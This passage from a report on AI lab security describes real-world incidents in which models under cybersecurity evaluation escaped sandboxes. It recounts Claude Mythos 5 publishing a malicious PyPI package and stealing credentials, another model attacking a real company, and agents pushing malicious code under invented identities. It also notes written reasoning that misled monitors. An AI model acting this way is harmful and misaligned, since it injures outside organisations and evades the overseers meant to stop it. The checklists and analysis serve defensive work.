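OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

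The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment did have internet access, and neither company had noticed.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, as soon as it saw signs of a problem. It made that decision much faster than OpenAI had in June. But the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach hadn't detected anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

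In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The package was available for less than an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it, but 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained credentials from that system and used them to get into the company's database.

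So a safety evaluation led to a supply chain attack on strangers. The waiting period recommended earlier for new packages would have protected an ordinary user, but a company whose business is to open new packages can't wait, so it needs to open them on machines without useful credentials.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it identified the target as real.

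Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers reran the research model from the point where it had stopped, it usually carried on attacking, so it may have stopped in the real incident only by luck.

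A lab should therefore treat a model's willingness to stop as a bonus. It isn't a boundary.

The two companies' failures call for different checks. A connection test from inside Anthropic's environment would have revealed the internet access. The same test at OpenAI would have failed to connect, and staff would have wrongly concluded that the sandbox was sealed. To find OpenAI's problem, someone had to examine the services the sandbox could reach or deliberately attack them.

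### What monitoring adds

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Seven runs were involved in its four incidents. If a lab reviews a random 10% of its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of seven bad runs is

1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

At 1%, the chance is about 7%. Even a lucky sample only helps after the damage.

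OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning, as well as their actions, in all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour. People also received an alert two weeks before the breach and decided not to act on it.

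Anthropic's tests also show that a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The safeguards that protect customers aren't a good substitute either. They would have blocked Anthropic's three main incidents, but they were triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, apparently because the instructions were to carry out an attack. The lab could hardly run the evaluation with those safeguards on.

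A monitor for a hacking test has to check which system each action is aimed at, because scanning the assigned target is part of the test but scanning a package proxy is a reason to stop. Network rules can make much of this distinction without any analysis of what the model writes.

Asking a person to approve each action is less promising. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Its engineers have put more effort into limiting what an agent can reach. That approach seems right for evaluations too, especially when a lab runs thousands of them.

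### Before a high-risk evaluation starts

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It sets out practices for anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The checklist below draws on those practices and on what went wrong at OpenAI.

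| What to verify | How to check it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can't reach the internet | Try to connect from inside, before every evaluation | Anthropic's tests had an open connection that nobody had noticed |
| No service it can reach provides another way out | List each service, then list what that service can reach | OpenAI's proxy had the access that its sandboxes lacked |
| Packages are already installed, or come from a mirror with no internet connection | Disconnect the mirror and see whether the test still works | A test that needs live downloads needs a route out |
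| Runs don't share credentials or places to write | Leave a harmless file in one run and look for it in another | OpenAI's agents built a message board |
| The sandbox holds no model API key or other valuable credential | Search its files and environment variables | Stolen keys make an escape more damaging |
| The sandbox resists a deliberate escape attempt | Have the tested model try, under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox | A connection test won't find an unknown flaw |
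| Each task has a solution and its target is working | Run a known solution | Agents that can't finish a task tend to look outside it |
| The instructions define the scope | State the permitted targets and actions | Anthropic's prompts didn't limit where Claude could look |
| Somebody can stop the evaluation | Trigger a false alert and time the response | OpenAI took five and a half hours on 19 July |

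The instruction should be a rule, such as "do not access the internet". Anthropic's prompts had instead stated, falsely, that there was no internet access. A model that is told this and then finds a connection may conclude that the internet it can see is fake. Clear instructions won't contain a model that ignores them, but they take almost no effort to write.

When a lab checks that tasks are solvable, it can't simply remove every task that no model has solved, because those tasks would reveal a new ability. It can instead ask the people who wrote each task for a working solution. If they don't have one, the lab should leave the task out or run it with a shorter time limit, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe the sandbox the longer they worked.

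Anthropic permits one outside connection, to the model's API. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, as Inspect does, the sandbox may not need even that connection. If an agent has to call the model from inside the sandbox, the server that relays its calls belongs on the list of reachable services.

A lab should also run these tests on separate machines from those that store its weights, and use separate accounts. Anthropic reports that its evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. This limited the possible damage to Anthropic but did not protect outside organisations.

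### When to stop

Before the evaluation begins, the lab should write down what would be a reason to stop it, because a responder who has to make up a rule in the middle of the night will be tempted to let an expensive run finish.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A connection, or an attempted one, to anything outside the stated scope | Block it, end the run automatically and alert somebody |
| Probing of the sandbox or of internal systems other than the target (27 June) | Pause the run, and end it unless somebody can explain the activity within 30 minutes |
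| Messages or files passing between separate runs | Stop every run that uses the service involved |
| A new account, permission or add-on that nobody authorised on a supporting service (5 July) | Stop every run that can reach the service, then take it offline |
| Unexpected use of a credential (19 July) | Stop the runs that could have obtained it, and revoke it |
| A monitor or log that stops working | Pause until it works again |

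The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's new rule. The response to a failed monitor is this report's addition. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring software, so a lab shouldn't assume that nothing is happening when its monitoring reports nothing.

These rules will stop some harmless runs, but a half-hour pause is much less disruptive than what followed at both companies. OpenAI paused training on its latest models, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused evaluations and some of its riskier training. As with file scanners, frequent false alarms would be a more serious problem. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks. Defining the scope of each test more precisely would keep ordinary attacks on the assigned target from raising alerts.

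The lab also needs a rule for restarting, and whoever approves a restart shouldn't be waiting for the scores. Before restarting, the lab should find out what caused the alert, search earlier runs for the same behaviour, and make a change that would still work if the model found another flaw. At OpenAI on 7 July, that change would have been disconnecting the proxy from the internet.

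## Limiting how research code can use the weights

A lab can keep a hacking test well away from its weights because the test doesn't need them, but most interpretability experiments do, so isolation alone isn't enough. The lab also has to decide how an experiment can use the weights and how much of what it reads can leave the network.

### Weight files or a service

The simplest arrangement is to let the researcher's account read the weight files. She can then load the model and run any experiment she can program, but every package she imports can read the files too.

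Alternatively, the lab can keep the weights on a server that loads the model and runs experiments for the researcher. Her own machine never holds the weights, so a malicious plotting library there can't copy them from memory or disk. The library can only send requests to the server in her name and read the replies.

How much it helps to keep the weights on a separate server depends on which requests the server accepts. Anthropic's Garcon ran any Python function a researcher sent and returned any block of weights on request, so an attacker with access to the researcher's machine would have gained almost as much as by having the weight files themselves. A server that accepted only a short list of operations, none of which returned weights, would give the attacker far less. Such a list is hard to write because it must be short enough to check but still allow useful research.

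### How NNsight and NDIF first worked

NNsight is an open-source interpretability library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that runs NNsight experiments on large models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois and is free for researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator. It exists to save people the cost of running the models themselves. Because those models are open, the service has little reason to keep their weights secret, but a lab with secret weights can still learn from NDIF's design.

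Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example. They prompt Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with "The truth is the" and strongly activate three neurons, which makes the model continue with "lie". In the 2024 design, the experiment went through these steps:

1. The researcher wrote the experiment in a marked block of Python. NNsight recorded each operation in a graph instead of running it immediately. Some connections in the graph read a value from the model, and others wrote a changed value back.
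2. She marked the values she wanted to keep, in this case the model's output.
3. NNsight converted the graph to JSON, a plain text format for data, and sent it to NDIF.
4. NDIF passed it to the machines that held the model. With a very large model, each machine had a slice of the weights but received the whole graph.
5. The machines ran the model and carried out the recorded operations at the right points.
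6. NDIF collected the marked values, and her computer downloaded them.

A server can inspect a graph like this before running it, because each operation has a name that a program can check against a list of allowed operations. NNsight's own list included all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on arrays, far more than a lab would want to permit near secret weights.

NDIF also restricted users to a copy of the model's parameters. This stops one person's experiment from spoiling another's, but it doesn't keep the parameters secret, because a thief could steal the copy.

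### What NNsight sends now

NNsight no longer works this way. It now takes the code out of the researcher's block, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet, according to the project's guide for AI agents. The *nnsight* page on PyPI describes version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, in similar terms. The researcher writes "ordinary Python", and the same code runs on her laptop or on NDIF.

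The format for remote experiments also changed. By January 2026, NNsight was sending experiments as compiled Python code. In version 0.5.16, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) replaced this with source code so that the researcher and the server could use different versions of Python. The new format is based on cloudpickle, an extension of pickle. He also added a way for researchers to send their own local modules with an experiment.

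NNsight now sends the server a program instead of a description that the server could check one operation at a time. In this respect it is closer to Garcon than to its own 2024 design. The change helps researchers a lot, because normal conditions, loops and print statements all work. But a lab that adopted NNsight because of the 2024 paper would get a different system from the one the paper describes.

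A server can still restrict the code it receives. NNsight's technical documentation lists a "Python Module Whitelist" under remote execution, which suggests that submitted code can use only approved modules. This filter is useful, but restrictions inside Python are a weak boundary, according to Python's own security notes. When NNsight works with vLLM, the component that runs the model on the GPUs also unpacks the submitted code, so a lab should assume that the code can read the weights. It should therefore sandbox the whole server and limit its network access.

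The limit on output size should also count data returned by every route. Results mainly come back as values the researcher marks for saving, but NNsight also returns anything her code prints, as log messages. If the lab counted only saved values, she could easily exceed the limit through the log, even by accident.

The researcher also has to trust the server. Her computer opens the returned results with PyTorch's loading function, and NNsight has a mode in which the server sends part of an experiment back for her computer to run. These features are reasonable when her own lab runs the server, but less so when somebody else does.

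NNsight supports package installation controls better than many research tools do. PyPI verified that version 0.8.4 came from the project's own publishing pipeline, so a lab can require a record of this verification before installing it.

### Services that accept less

Some newer systems accept much less than a whole program. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that four choices describe how each one connects to a model: whether it reads or writes a value, what triggers it, which layers it uses, and which part of each layer. In their system, a developer specifies these choices and names a ready-made routine, called a kernel, to do the calculation.

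One example makes a model refuse certain requests. It reads the model's internal state at layer 12 and compares it with a stored direction. If the two are similar enough, it adds a second stored direction at layers 15 to 23. The description takes eight lines, which a reviewer could read in a minute or two.

The system rejects a description that names an unregistered kernel, leaves out a required setting or refers to a part of the model that isn't available. Fifteen kernels and eight access points were enough for all the surveyed methods.

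Blum and colleagues built OrigaMI for speed and do not present it as a security tool. Developers can register their own kernels, which are programs, so a lab that wanted to use the design for security would have to review each kernel and control who can add one. Speed was the main reason to let research code run beside the model, but OrigaMI's overhead was up to two orders of magnitude lower than that of existing frameworks, so a restricted service need not be slow.

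*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plugin that uses a configuration file to specify which of a model's internal values to capture. The plugin can record those values without affecting the model's answer, or it can change them. A lab could let most researchers record values and give fewer people permission to change them.

A service that accepts only descriptions can still have flaws. The July intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that got code to run through a loading script, which is obviously a program, and also through a template in the dataset's configuration. A restricted service should check each setting against a fixed list of permitted values and reject anything else.

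### What researchers would lose

A fixed list of operations suits established methods, such as applying a probe or adding a steering vector, but is a poor fit for inventing new ones. Blum and colleagues could cover all 20 methods in their survey because those methods already existed, but a researcher with a new idea may need a kernel that nobody has written. Researchers who study the weights directly, for example by looking for patterns in one layer's numbers, would need an operation that returns weights or a safe summary of them. Fine-tuning would also need special treatment.

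Limits on results cause a different problem. Suppose the service returns at most 10 megabytes per run, and a researcher makes 200 runs a day. Even if an attacker found a way to make it return weights, copying a 1-terabyte model through her account would take

1,000,000 MB / (10 MB × 200 per day) = 500 days

If the activations for one token at one layer are 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, or 20 kilobytes, the same 10 megabytes would hold activations for 500 tokens. That is enough for a chart about a single page of text but far too little for a collection like Goodfire's, which covered 3 billion tokens. Anyone training a sparse autoencoder would have to do it inside the protected network and take out only the charts and summary figures.

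The table compares the options.

| Arrangement | What the researcher sends | What a malicious package on her machine could get | Research it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to weight files | Nothing; she loads the model herself | The weights | None |
| Server that runs submitted Python (Garcon, current NNsight) | A program | Whatever the server's sandbox and output limits allow | Little, apart from bulk export if the lab limits it |
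| Server with a closed list of operations | Layers, operations and settings | Only what those operations return | New operations until somebody reviews them, and most direct study of the weights |

A lab could make the closed list the default for its most valuable models and review requests for exceptions when work doesn't fit. Each approved job would run on an isolated machine inside the protected network, with one model and no outbound connection. Researchers could also do much of their early work elsewhere, on open models. NDIF encourages people to develop a method on a small local model and then run the same code on a large one. If a lab's researchers did this with open models, they would make most of their mistakes, and try most of their new packages, before working with secret weights.

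### Permissions that expire

Whichever arrangement the lab chooses, some account has to be able to read the weights. In the earlier SAELens example, the job was limited to read-only access to a single model. The lab can also make that access expire.

Suppose a researcher needs a model's weights for six hours a week. With permanent access, somebody who steals her credentials can use them at any of the week's 168 hours. With access that expires after each session, the thief's opportunity shrinks to

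6 / 168 ≈ 3.6% of the week

Credentials that expire after six hours help a great deal against an attacker who steals them and tries to use them weeks later, which is how both LiteLLM attacks started. They do nothing against a malicious package inside the job, because the package runs while the credentials are still valid.

### Approval by two people

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several of the more than 100 new security controls, including two-party control. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

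Requiring a second person to approve requests makes one stolen account much less useful. The attacker would also have to fool or compromise the approver, and the request might alert somebody.

Two-person approval is less useful against a malicious dependency. The second person receives an honest request from a colleague with a sensible reason and approves it, and neither knows that the malicious package is already in the job. Approval would offer more protection if it applied to an exact job, specified by the model's name and digests of the code and all its packages. A package that changed after approval would then fail to run. The two people could still approve a version that was already malicious, so they would also need the waiting period recommended earlier.

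People who approve many access requests will probably pay less attention to each one, as happens with permission prompts for AI agents. A restricted service reduces the number of approvals because only the few people who maintain the server need direct access to the weights. The server itself checks everyone else's experiments.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard aims to protect weights from criminals, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights, among others. It excludes government programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and what it calls sophisticated insiders. That category includes anybody who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which would describe many interpretability researchers. A criminal group that got a malicious package into a job run by such a researcher would still be within the standard's scope, and Anthropic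 lists compromised software libraries among the attacks it considered. But the package would start with the researcher's permissions, and the standard was not designed to stop somebody who has those.

Other labs have described similar controls. In a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that access to stored research weights needed approval from more than one party, and that its research environment could connect only to listed internet addresses. The second control may not be enough, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out through a service that the rules permitted. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a level at which nobody outside the core research team would have unilateral access to a model's weights. This was a measure for more dangerous future models, so it isn't evidence that the control was in use.

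### Lists of permitted programs

An ordinary computer runs any program its user opens. With an allowlist, the operating system runs only programs the administrator has approved. It usually identifies them by their digest or the developer's signature.

Anthropic introduced lists of permitted programs as part of ASL-3, along with software that monitors its devices for suspicious behaviour. It says that together they block "less sophisticated malware", which seems accurate. For example, such a list would probably have stopped the password stealer from the fake OpenAI repository, even after the page had fooled the user.

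In the March attack on LiteLLM, by contrast, the malicious code was written in Python, which a research machine has to permit. The operating system checks that the Python interpreter is approved, but Python then loads whatever packages are installed. The list of approved programs won't stop a malicious package unless those packages are on it too.

For research code, the equivalent of a permitted-program list is a fixed set of packages with known digests, installed from the lab's mirror. A server that runs only listed operations also restricts what a permitted program can do. Permitted-program lists are still useful on laptops, where people open email attachments and browse model pages, because an attacker could reach the research network from a laptop.

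### Encryption and confidential computing

Encrypting weights in storage protects them from someone who copies a file or removes a disk without getting the key, and encrypting them in transit protects them from someone who intercepts network traffic. Anthropic lists encryption among its measures, and most large companies would use both kinds. But a program has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and on an ordinary machine they are then readable in memory.

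Confidential computing reduces the exposure of the weights. The processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators, cannot access. Before the weights arrive, the hardware computes and signs a digest of the software that has started in the protected area, a step known as attestation. A separate key server compares this digest with an approved one. If they match, the server releases the key, and the software decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

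This protects well against a dishonest administrator at a cloud company or malware elsewhere on the same machine, but not against a malicious package inside the protected area. The package runs in the same program as the model and can read the decrypted weights just as easily.

Attestation does help when somebody adds or replaces a package after the lab has approved the software, because the digest changes and the key server doesn't release the key. But attestation suits finished software better than research. Every new version of every package needs a new approval, and a digest taken at the start doesn't cover a Python function that a researcher submits an hour later. A service with a closed list of operations avoids the second problem, because researchers send it settings, not code.

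OpenAI argued in May 2024 for AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until they reached the GPU. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes much further and proposes buildings for running models that are meant to resist attacks by the most capable governments. They would have strict internal partitions and network links that can physically carry data in only one direction, and engineers would verify parts of the design mathematically. RAND says they can be built today with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response. They would suit a finished model that answers requests, but a research group that changes its code daily would find them very hard to work in.

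### Limits on outbound volume

All the controls described so far are meant to keep an attacker from reading the weights. A limit on outbound volume slows the removal of the weights once an attacker has read them.

Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold weights, and calls this its most unusual ASL-3 control. Unusual traffic can trigger a block. The limit helps the defender because model weights are large and therefore take longer to copy out. In May 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy a model out unnoticed. They may well be tighter by now.

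The sum is simple. Take an illustrative model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each:

1 trillion bytes × 8 = 8 trillion bits

At 10 gigabits per second, a fast connection for one server, the transfer takes

8 trillion / 10 billion = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At 10 megabits per second, which is slower than most home connections, it takes

8 trillion / 10 million = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

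The table gives some speeds in between, with a 1-megabyte document for comparison.

| Outbound limit | 1-terabyte model | 1-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Under a hundredth of a second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | Under a tenth of a second |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 0.8 seconds |
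| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 8 seconds |

Times depend on how the lab stores the model. If it also keeps a compressed copy at half a byte per parameter, they halve.

Without an automatic block, a 13-minute transfer would finish before anyone could notice, investigate and stop it, but nine days is enough time for a person to do so if someone is monitoring the traffic. A transfer at a steady 10 megabits per second sends out about 108 gigabytes a day. If the environment normally sends 1 gigabyte a day, that is a hundredfold increase, and any sensible alert would catch it. If it normally sends 500 gigabytes, the theft might look like normal daily variation.

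If the alert goes off on Friday evening and nobody reads it for three days, the thief will have about a third of the model. A third of the weights probably won't be usable as a model, so the lab will still have prevented most of the harm. If the limit were 100 megabits per second, the thief would have the whole model by Saturday night.

The limit on outbound bandwidth has to apply to the whole environment, because ten machines each allowed 10 megabits per second could together send out the model in 22 hours.

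Interpretability research makes it harder to limit how fast data can leave the protected environment. Goodfire's 33 terabytes of activations would take about 10 months to leave at 10 megabits per second. If researchers regularly move that much data out, the lab can't set a low limit. To set one, it has to pay for storage and computing for activations inside the environment and let out only the results. Anthropic found that introducing limits forced it to learn where its data was going, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. That may be the most useful effect of the limits in the first year.

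The limit does not protect small amounts of data, as the last column of the table shows. A credential of 100 characters can be copied out in under a thousandth of a second, even at the slowest speed. A design document or a full set of secret test questions takes seconds. An attacker who steals a credential can use it from outside, perhaps to reach another copy of the weights on a network with a higher limit. So the limit should cover every place where the lab keeps a copy, and the lab still needs to keep credentials out of research jobs.

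### The public record of weight theft

No public case has come to light of somebody stealing a frontier model's weights through a safety tool.

The best-known leaks of model weights happened because a company gave people the files. In March 2023, about a week after Meta started providing the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, somebody posted them online. In January 2024, somebody at an early customer of the French AI company Mistral leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models. Neither leak required malicious software. Both are good reasons to offer access to a model through a service instead of giving out the files, since a person who can only send requests has no file to post.

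The LiteLLM attacks and the escape of OpenAI's agents came closer to theft through a safety tool because both exposed credentials, but nobody has reported that either reached model weights.

The absence of known cases is moderately good evidence that this kind of theft isn't common among people who publish or sell what they take. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because Meta and Mistral learned of their leaks when somebody posted the files, which a spy would not do. Theft through a safety tool would also be unusually hard to recognise afterwards. The tool would read the weights under the researcher's account, during a job that is supposed to read them, so the storage log would show an ordinary entry. A lab that discovered a theft might also prefer not to announce it.

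A theft would differ most from research in its outbound traffic. A lab should therefore keep its traffic records for months, on a system that research accounts can't change, and match large transfers to the jobs that made them. Without such records, the lab could not tell whether anyone had copied its weights.

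## Giving outside auditors access

The limits in the previous section apply to a lab's own researchers, who work on machines it manages. An outside auditor may want much of the same access but works for somebody else, often on computers the lab has never inspected. Auditors can find more problems when they can look inside a model, but each auditor also adds people, machines and software that an attacker could use to reach the model.

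### What deeper access can find

Most outside evaluators send a model prompts and read its answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that nobody can cover the enormous range of possible inputs this way, and that the method has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million and an auditor tries 10,000 random prompts. The chance that she sees the behaviour even once is

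1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Gradients measure how much a model's output would change if its input or weights changed slightly. An auditor can use them to work towards a trigger phrase instead of guessing. Tlaie and Farrell note that she can find hidden tampering this way without seeing the code that trained the model.

Some tests require access to a model's activations. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, wants this access because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently after release, and its written reasoning might never mention the test. An auditor who can change activations can try to suppress the ones associated with being tested, then check whether the model behaves worse.

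Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, lets an auditor estimate what the model could do if somebody removed its safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model on examples of a dangerous task gets a more reliable upper limit on its abilities than one who has to work around its refusals with prompts.

Even a little extra access can help. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor who sees only the answers needs thousands of attempts to estimate the rate. If the lab also shows her the probability the model assigns to each token, she can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly.

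Neither paper measured how much more an auditor finds with deeper access. Alejandro Tlaie co-wrote both, and Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends. But the basic claim that deeper access helps auditors is hard to dispute, because an auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test.

### The case against handing over weights

The simplest way to allow all these tests is to give the auditor a copy of the weights. The lab can't take that copy back, and it loses most of its protection because its limits on outbound traffic and its two-person approvals don't apply on the auditor's network.

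The risk grows with each copy. Suppose a lab has a 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and four auditors, with smaller security teams, each have a 5% chance of losing their copies. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − (0.98 × 0.95^4) ≈ 20%

The percentages are invented, but a lab that spends heavily on its own security would gain little from it if several less secure organisations held the same files.

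Auditors can also learn valuable things without the files. Charnock and colleagues warn that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and that activations and gradients might help someone reconstruct its weights. The studies they cite for recovering parameters and weights are from 2018 and 2021, so it is unclear how well those methods would work on a current frontier model. A more immediate risk is that a criminal could get hold of an auditor's key and use the version being tested, which often has its safeguards off.

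Something similar may already have happened with a contractor. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that unauthorised users gained access to the restricted model through another company. The entry is an AI-written summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence for the details. It concerns use of the model, not theft of its weights.

These are good reasons to refuse a request for the weight files, but much weaker reasons to refuse white-box tests, because the lab can run those tests on its own machines and give the auditor the results.

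### Four ways to arrange access

Labs and researchers have used or proposed four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can verify | What the lab must trust | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface with extra permissions | How the model behind the interface behaves | The auditor's staff, test machines and storage of keys | Use of an unreleased model, and hints about its design |
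| Work on the lab's premises | Documents, staff accounts and, on lab machines, the model's internals | The visitors and any software they bring | Whatever visitors remember or write down |
| Remote service that returns only results | The results of her own experiments, if she trusts the lab's server | Its own sandbox and output limits | Information contained in permitted results |
| Secure enclave | That agreed code ran on a model with a known digest | The hardware, the enclave software and the approved code | The results, and anything a flaw in those parts lets out |

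**An interface** is the easiest kind of access to set up. The lab gives the auditor an API key with permissions that customers don't have, such as turning off safety filters, seeing token probabilities or fine-tuning. Because the weights stay on the lab's servers, an attacker who completely took over the auditor's machines would still not get the weights. However, the auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether she is testing the model that the lab will release.

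**Visits** let auditors answer questions they can't answer through an interface, such as whether staff follow the lab's written procedures. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. It has since happened on a small scale. METR (2026) placed a researcher inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents, and outside reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face incident. Other industries have long used escorts, document rooms and accounts that expire automatically to protect secrets during such visits.

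**A remote service** lets the auditor send an experiment to the lab, as researchers do with NNsight. This is the most practical arrangement for white-box tests she needs to repeat. The lab should treat her code like any other outside software. She has to accept that the lab can see her test questions and could train the model to pass them.

**An enclave** could solve that last problem. It uses confidential computing, described in the previous section, to keep the model secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the lab. Both sides approve the code beforehand, and only the agreed results come out. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Some require everyone to be online at the same time. For now, an enclave makes most sense for a short, fixed test with questions the lab must not see, such as a government's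 questions about weapons.

Most audits could combine an interface for ordinary tests, a remote service for examining the model's internals, and a visit to the lab for documents and interviews, so no auditor would need a copy of the weights.

### What evaluators have actually received

METR has published the most detail about its access. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted version of a later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, 2026).

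For METR's broadest exercise so far, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. Under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, raw reasoning still counts as black-box access, because it is text the model produces.

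Access to internal documents can matter as much to auditors as access to a model's activations. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) rejected Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." That would have been much harder to judge from the public report alone. METR published its view even though it depends on Anthropic for access, which is some evidence that a voluntary arrangement can produce real criticism.

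The UK AI Security Institute says it can turn off the filters that stop customers from using models for cyberattacks. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work in 2025 in which developers gave the institute and its American counterpart deep access to their systems to test safeguards.

Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In a few days, an auditor can run tests she has already built, but she will rarely have time to write new ones or find out why a surprising result occurred.

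Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. After the exercise at Anthropic, METR gave the company the full 26-page report and gave some METR staff a redacted version. These precautions make sense against leaks in conversation, but they wouldn't stop a malicious package on a test machine.

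### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, the UK institute compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

The sandbox worked, and UK AISI found no attempt to break out of it or attack the institute's own systems. The agents used an internet connection that staff had provided for downloading tools, but nobody had told them how they could use it. Staff had also turned off the models' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible without going beyond its scope.

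The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so the percentages are weak evidence of how either model would behave elsewhere.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute that hosted this attempted supply chain attack on outside software also publishes Inspect, which many labs install.

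General security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the activity had started three days earlier, and the institute had no monitor on the evaluation itself. UK AISI says it found that the activity caused no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

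The two labs' models also affected each other. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible. An evaluator that tests several companies' models can therefore connect them in ways that no company would allow on its own network.

UK AISI had been looking for weaknesses in its systems. In April, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name and worked out who was operating it. Early in July, it published a case study on using models to find misconfigurations in its research platform. Such a search would probably not have flagged the internet access, because staff had allowed it deliberately. UK AISI says it had once judged that risk acceptable and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

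UK AISI published an update on its security changes and remaining work on 1 October. It is now adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Staff will have to justify internet access each time.

### The Irregular incidents

Irregular's tests had internet access by accident. Besides the Claude incidents described earlier, models from OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real systems from these tests.

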